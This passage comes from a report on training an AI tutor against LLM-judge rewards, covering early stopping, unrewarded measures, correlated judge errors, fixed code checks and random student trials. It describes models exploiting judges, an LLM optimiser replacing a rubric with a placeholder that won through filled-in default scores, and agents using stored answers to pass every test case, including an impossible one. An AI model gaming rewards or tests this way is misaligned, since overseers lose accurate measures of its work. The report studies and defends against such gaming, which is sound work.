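| 60 | 4.39 | 3.65 | 0.74 | 3.72 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 4.55 | 3.45 | 1.10 | 3.80 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.65 | 3.36 | 1.29 | 3.85 | 0.49 |

Training stops at step 100, and the team returns to the copy from step 40. By step 40 the gap had already grown by 0.18, although teachers were rating the replies higher than before. If the team had used only the judge's scores, it would have chosen the copy from step 100, which teachers rated lowest.

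The threshold has to allow for noise. If single ratings differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.8, an average of 50 has a standard error of 0.11. The prediction also has a standard error, about 0.08 if it rests on 100 ratings of A. The combined standard error is 0.14, so a harmless copy would fall 0.3 short at a given check only about 1.5% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because the line is less certain at high judge scores. With a threshold this cautious, the team would usually miss a real shortfall of 0.1 or 0.2. Five checks also take 250 ratings, more than the team's original budget.

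*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule of stopping a run after two consecutive declines in a measure that isn't part of the reward. In simulations, 98% of the runs the rule stopped were deteriorating. It stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, while stopping every run at a fixed point ended about 65% of them. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

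However, the healthy runs in these simulations kept improving. If A's true quality stayed level and the ratings were noisy, any three consecutive averages would fall steadily by chance one time in six. Over six averages, the rule would stop about half of such runs. The team loses little by stopping a tutor that isn't improving, but it shouldn't take the stop as evidence that A had begun to exploit the judge.

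The team can also slow the decline. Yang and colleagues left a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single criterion counted every time. When they trained their largest model on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Because the score still fell, the team would also need to stop training in time.

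### Measures to keep out of the reward

A tutor can learn to exploit anything that enters its reward, so the team needs some measures that never do.

| Measure | How the team uses it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family | Compares replies by old and new copies of A, without the rubric | Errors that language models share |
| A panel of teachers | Rates new replies without knowing which copy wrote them | Rare faults, and replies that teachers like but students don't learn from |
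| Counts by code | Track repeated sentences, reply length and leaked answers | Any fault that nobody thought to count |

Counts are the easiest check to run and can cover every reply. When the model trained on the adaptivity index began copying stock phrases, a count of repeated sentences would have shown this before any educator read a plan. *The learner who does not learn* recommends reporting such counts beside the score but not including them in it. It also suggests testing adaptation with pairs of learners who differ in one respect. If a model gives the same hint to a student who has tried the problem and one who hasn't, it is probably ignoring the difference.

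Teachers can notice faults that nobody thought to count, but they read few replies. A fault that appears in 1% of replies has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. Teachers also need to see some bad work. In the index experiment, agreement between raters (alpha) was about zero when nearly all the plans were good and 0.27 once the set included degraded ones. The team could add a few deliberately poor replies to each batch and leave them out of the averages.

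The second judge should not have access to the rubric, so that it can detect problems the rubric omits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect graders, describes an LLM agent that Wang and colleagues built to detect reward hacking in training outputs without access to the judge. The agent flagged all six runs in which a model had exploited a planted bias. Biases that nobody planted could be subtler than self-praise or favoured words, and may be harder for the agent to detect.

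Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collect its answers, and compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the model learns the rubric. In four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from a panel of stronger judges, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

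The team could use this measure if it trains an open model, but the measure wouldn't reveal a bad rubric. With the stronger training judge, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original medical model.

Using any of these measures to choose a copy of A also tends to inflate the chosen copy's score slightly. The copy that teachers rated highest at step 40 may have been partly lucky, so the team should collect new ratings of it before reporting how good it is.

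### Errors that every model shares

Adding judges helps less than you might expect, because they tend to be wrong about the same items. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, $n$ judges are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, by the formula used earlier for replies from one session. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they don't. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

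*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar in training. Their weaker judge wrongly passed about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Both judges passed partly met criteria, inferred content that wasn't there, and accepted text that was only on the right topic. Two tutoring judges might both credit A with correcting a misconception when it had only mentioned fractions, so teachers should also read some replies on which the judges agree.

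### Fixed checks that overrule the judge

The software around a judge can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which an LLM rewrites prompts and the best-scoring versions are kept. The systems reviewed contracts, legal compliance and code. In an early prototype, the LLM replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt as its best version.

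Wahi lets simple code overrule an LLM's approval, but never the reverse. Before an edit takes effect, code checks how large it is, how many examples it adds, whether it tells the system to read files or run commands, and whether the output still has the right format. The system then reruns its test cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate has dropped. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 changes that these checks blocked or reversed. An LLM reviewer had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

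Wahi had also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt. The judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores over six rounds:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
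| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric had reached a plateau and that only constraining the order of the output helped. The numbers are too small to support this. The first five rounds differ by at most two directories, and the sixth beat the fifth by only five. Even if those five were the only ones to change, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so the table mostly measures how well one LLM agreed with another. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, asking a model to reason first did not bring similar gains.

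The evidence for the fixed checks has gaps too. Wahi ran no comparison without them, so we don't know how much worse the results would have been. Two of the 13 rejections were for exceeding a limit on added examples that was stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions. Wahi also counts the placeholder incident among the 13, but says a human audit caught it. The case for such checks doesn't depend much on the count, though, because checking that a rating exists takes almost no effort and persuasive wording in a reply can't change the result.

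For tutor A, the software should treat a missing score as an error and never fill one in. A reply that states the final answer before the student has made an attempt should get zero, regardless of the judge's score. The team could also plant test cases that no honest system can pass, as Wahi did. When Wahi's contract-reviewing agents found stored answers on their computer, they passed all 47 cases, including an impossible one. Without access to the files, they passed 68%. In a tutoring test, the team might add the criterion "mentions the student's dog, Biscuit" to a conversation that never mentions a dog. A pass would mean that A had access to the rubric or that the judge gave credit for something missing from the reply.

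If the leakage rule affects the reward, A may learn to leak answers in ways that the code doesn't detect. The team therefore needs a separate, broader measure of leakage that isn't used in the reward.

### Random audits after release

Suppose A passes every check and the team releases it. The team then uses the rule described earlier to decide from the judge score whether to ship, test or drop each later change. Schultzberg shows that the team can't see when this rule fails, because it now runs trials only on changes with middling scores. If large gains in judge score stop helping students, perhaps because new versions have begun to exploit the judge, no trial will detect it, and the results of the trials that do run can look the same as before.

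The remedy is to pick a random share of the changes that the rule would release and test them on students anyway. This need not delay a release, because most students can get the new version while a small group keeps the old one. The choice has to be random, because auditing only the changes the team doubts wouldn't show whether the others help students.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and accepts a 10% risk that a released change is useless or harmful. From the seventh period, large gains in judge score no longer meant better outcomes, and the share of useless or harmful releases rose to 31%. Monitoring the ordinary trials detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. Auditing 40% of releases detected it in 96%, typically after three and a half periods.

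That speed depended on the simulated company releasing about 19 changes per period, and detection still took roughly 27 audits. A team that releases ten changes a year and audits four of them would need more than six years to complete that many. A small team should therefore test every major change, including any newly trained tutor, on students and audit a random sample of the rest. Both kinds of trial will miss harm that is too small to detect or that appears only after the final test.

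### How many students a trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula given earlier requires

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

students per group, where 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$ before rounding. A test before the trial reduces this number, because it explains some of the differences between students that would otherwise count as noise. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the team can multiply by $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, which brings the number down to about 200.

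| Difference to detect | Students per group | With a pre-test correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 801 |
| 0.05 | 6,279 | 3,202 |

These figures assume the team assigns students individually. If it gives whole classes of 25 the same version and classmates' scores correlate at 0.1, it needs about $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$ times as many students.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared the exam scores of 770 students in two groups. The standard error of the difference was 0.072, exactly as the formula predicts. Adjusting for school, grade and survey answers reduced it only to 0.067, so these variables were a poor substitute for a strong pre-test. The trial started with 1,047 students, but the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating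 or were not comparable with the rest. At the same rate of exclusion, a team that needs 393 students per group should enrol about 530 per group.

An audit mainly needs to rule out harm, which is harder than detecting a large benefit. With 393 students per group and no pre-test, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is ±0.14 standard deviations, so a trial that found no difference still could not rule out a loss of 0.1.

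### Rewarding what learners do

Chung and colleagues also offer a system that adapted to what students did, as an alternative to optimising a judge's opinion of the tutor. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course in which they could all use the same chatbot. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem.

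The program used an LLM to track how students worked, not to rate teaching. The LLM counted how many serious attempts a student needed, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo, and assessed how productively the student used the chatbot. The program used this to estimate the student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted performance, and assigned the first problem in it. After each problem, it updated its estimates and planned again.

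Students with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam with no devices allowed (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28). A trial of this size had about a 60% chance of detecting such an effect, and significant results from trials like this tend to be overestimates. The benefit seems to have gone mainly to beginners, who gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

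Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with adaptive practice spent more time and made more attempts. The researchers think this engagement explains the gain, but acknowledge that they didn't assign engagement at random, so something else may have caused both the engagement and the gain. An LLM judge also rated the adaptive group's conversations higher on how productively students used the chatbot. The judge's scores and learning did rise together here, but this is only one trial, and the judge was scoring the students' side of the conversation.

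The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no meaningful differences in exam scores. All the versions withheld direct answers, so they may have differed too little to affect scores. Still, a team with limited money might do better to improve its choice of problems than to keep refining its chatbot's replies.

Rewarding what learners do can still go wrong. A program could reduce the number of attempts students need by setting easier problems, much as the tutor trained by Scarlatos and colleagues learned to ask easier questions. Chung and colleagues limited this risk. Their program could choose only among four difficulty levels, teaching assistants had checked the problems, and every student had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. A tutor that writes its own replies has far more ways to raise its score.
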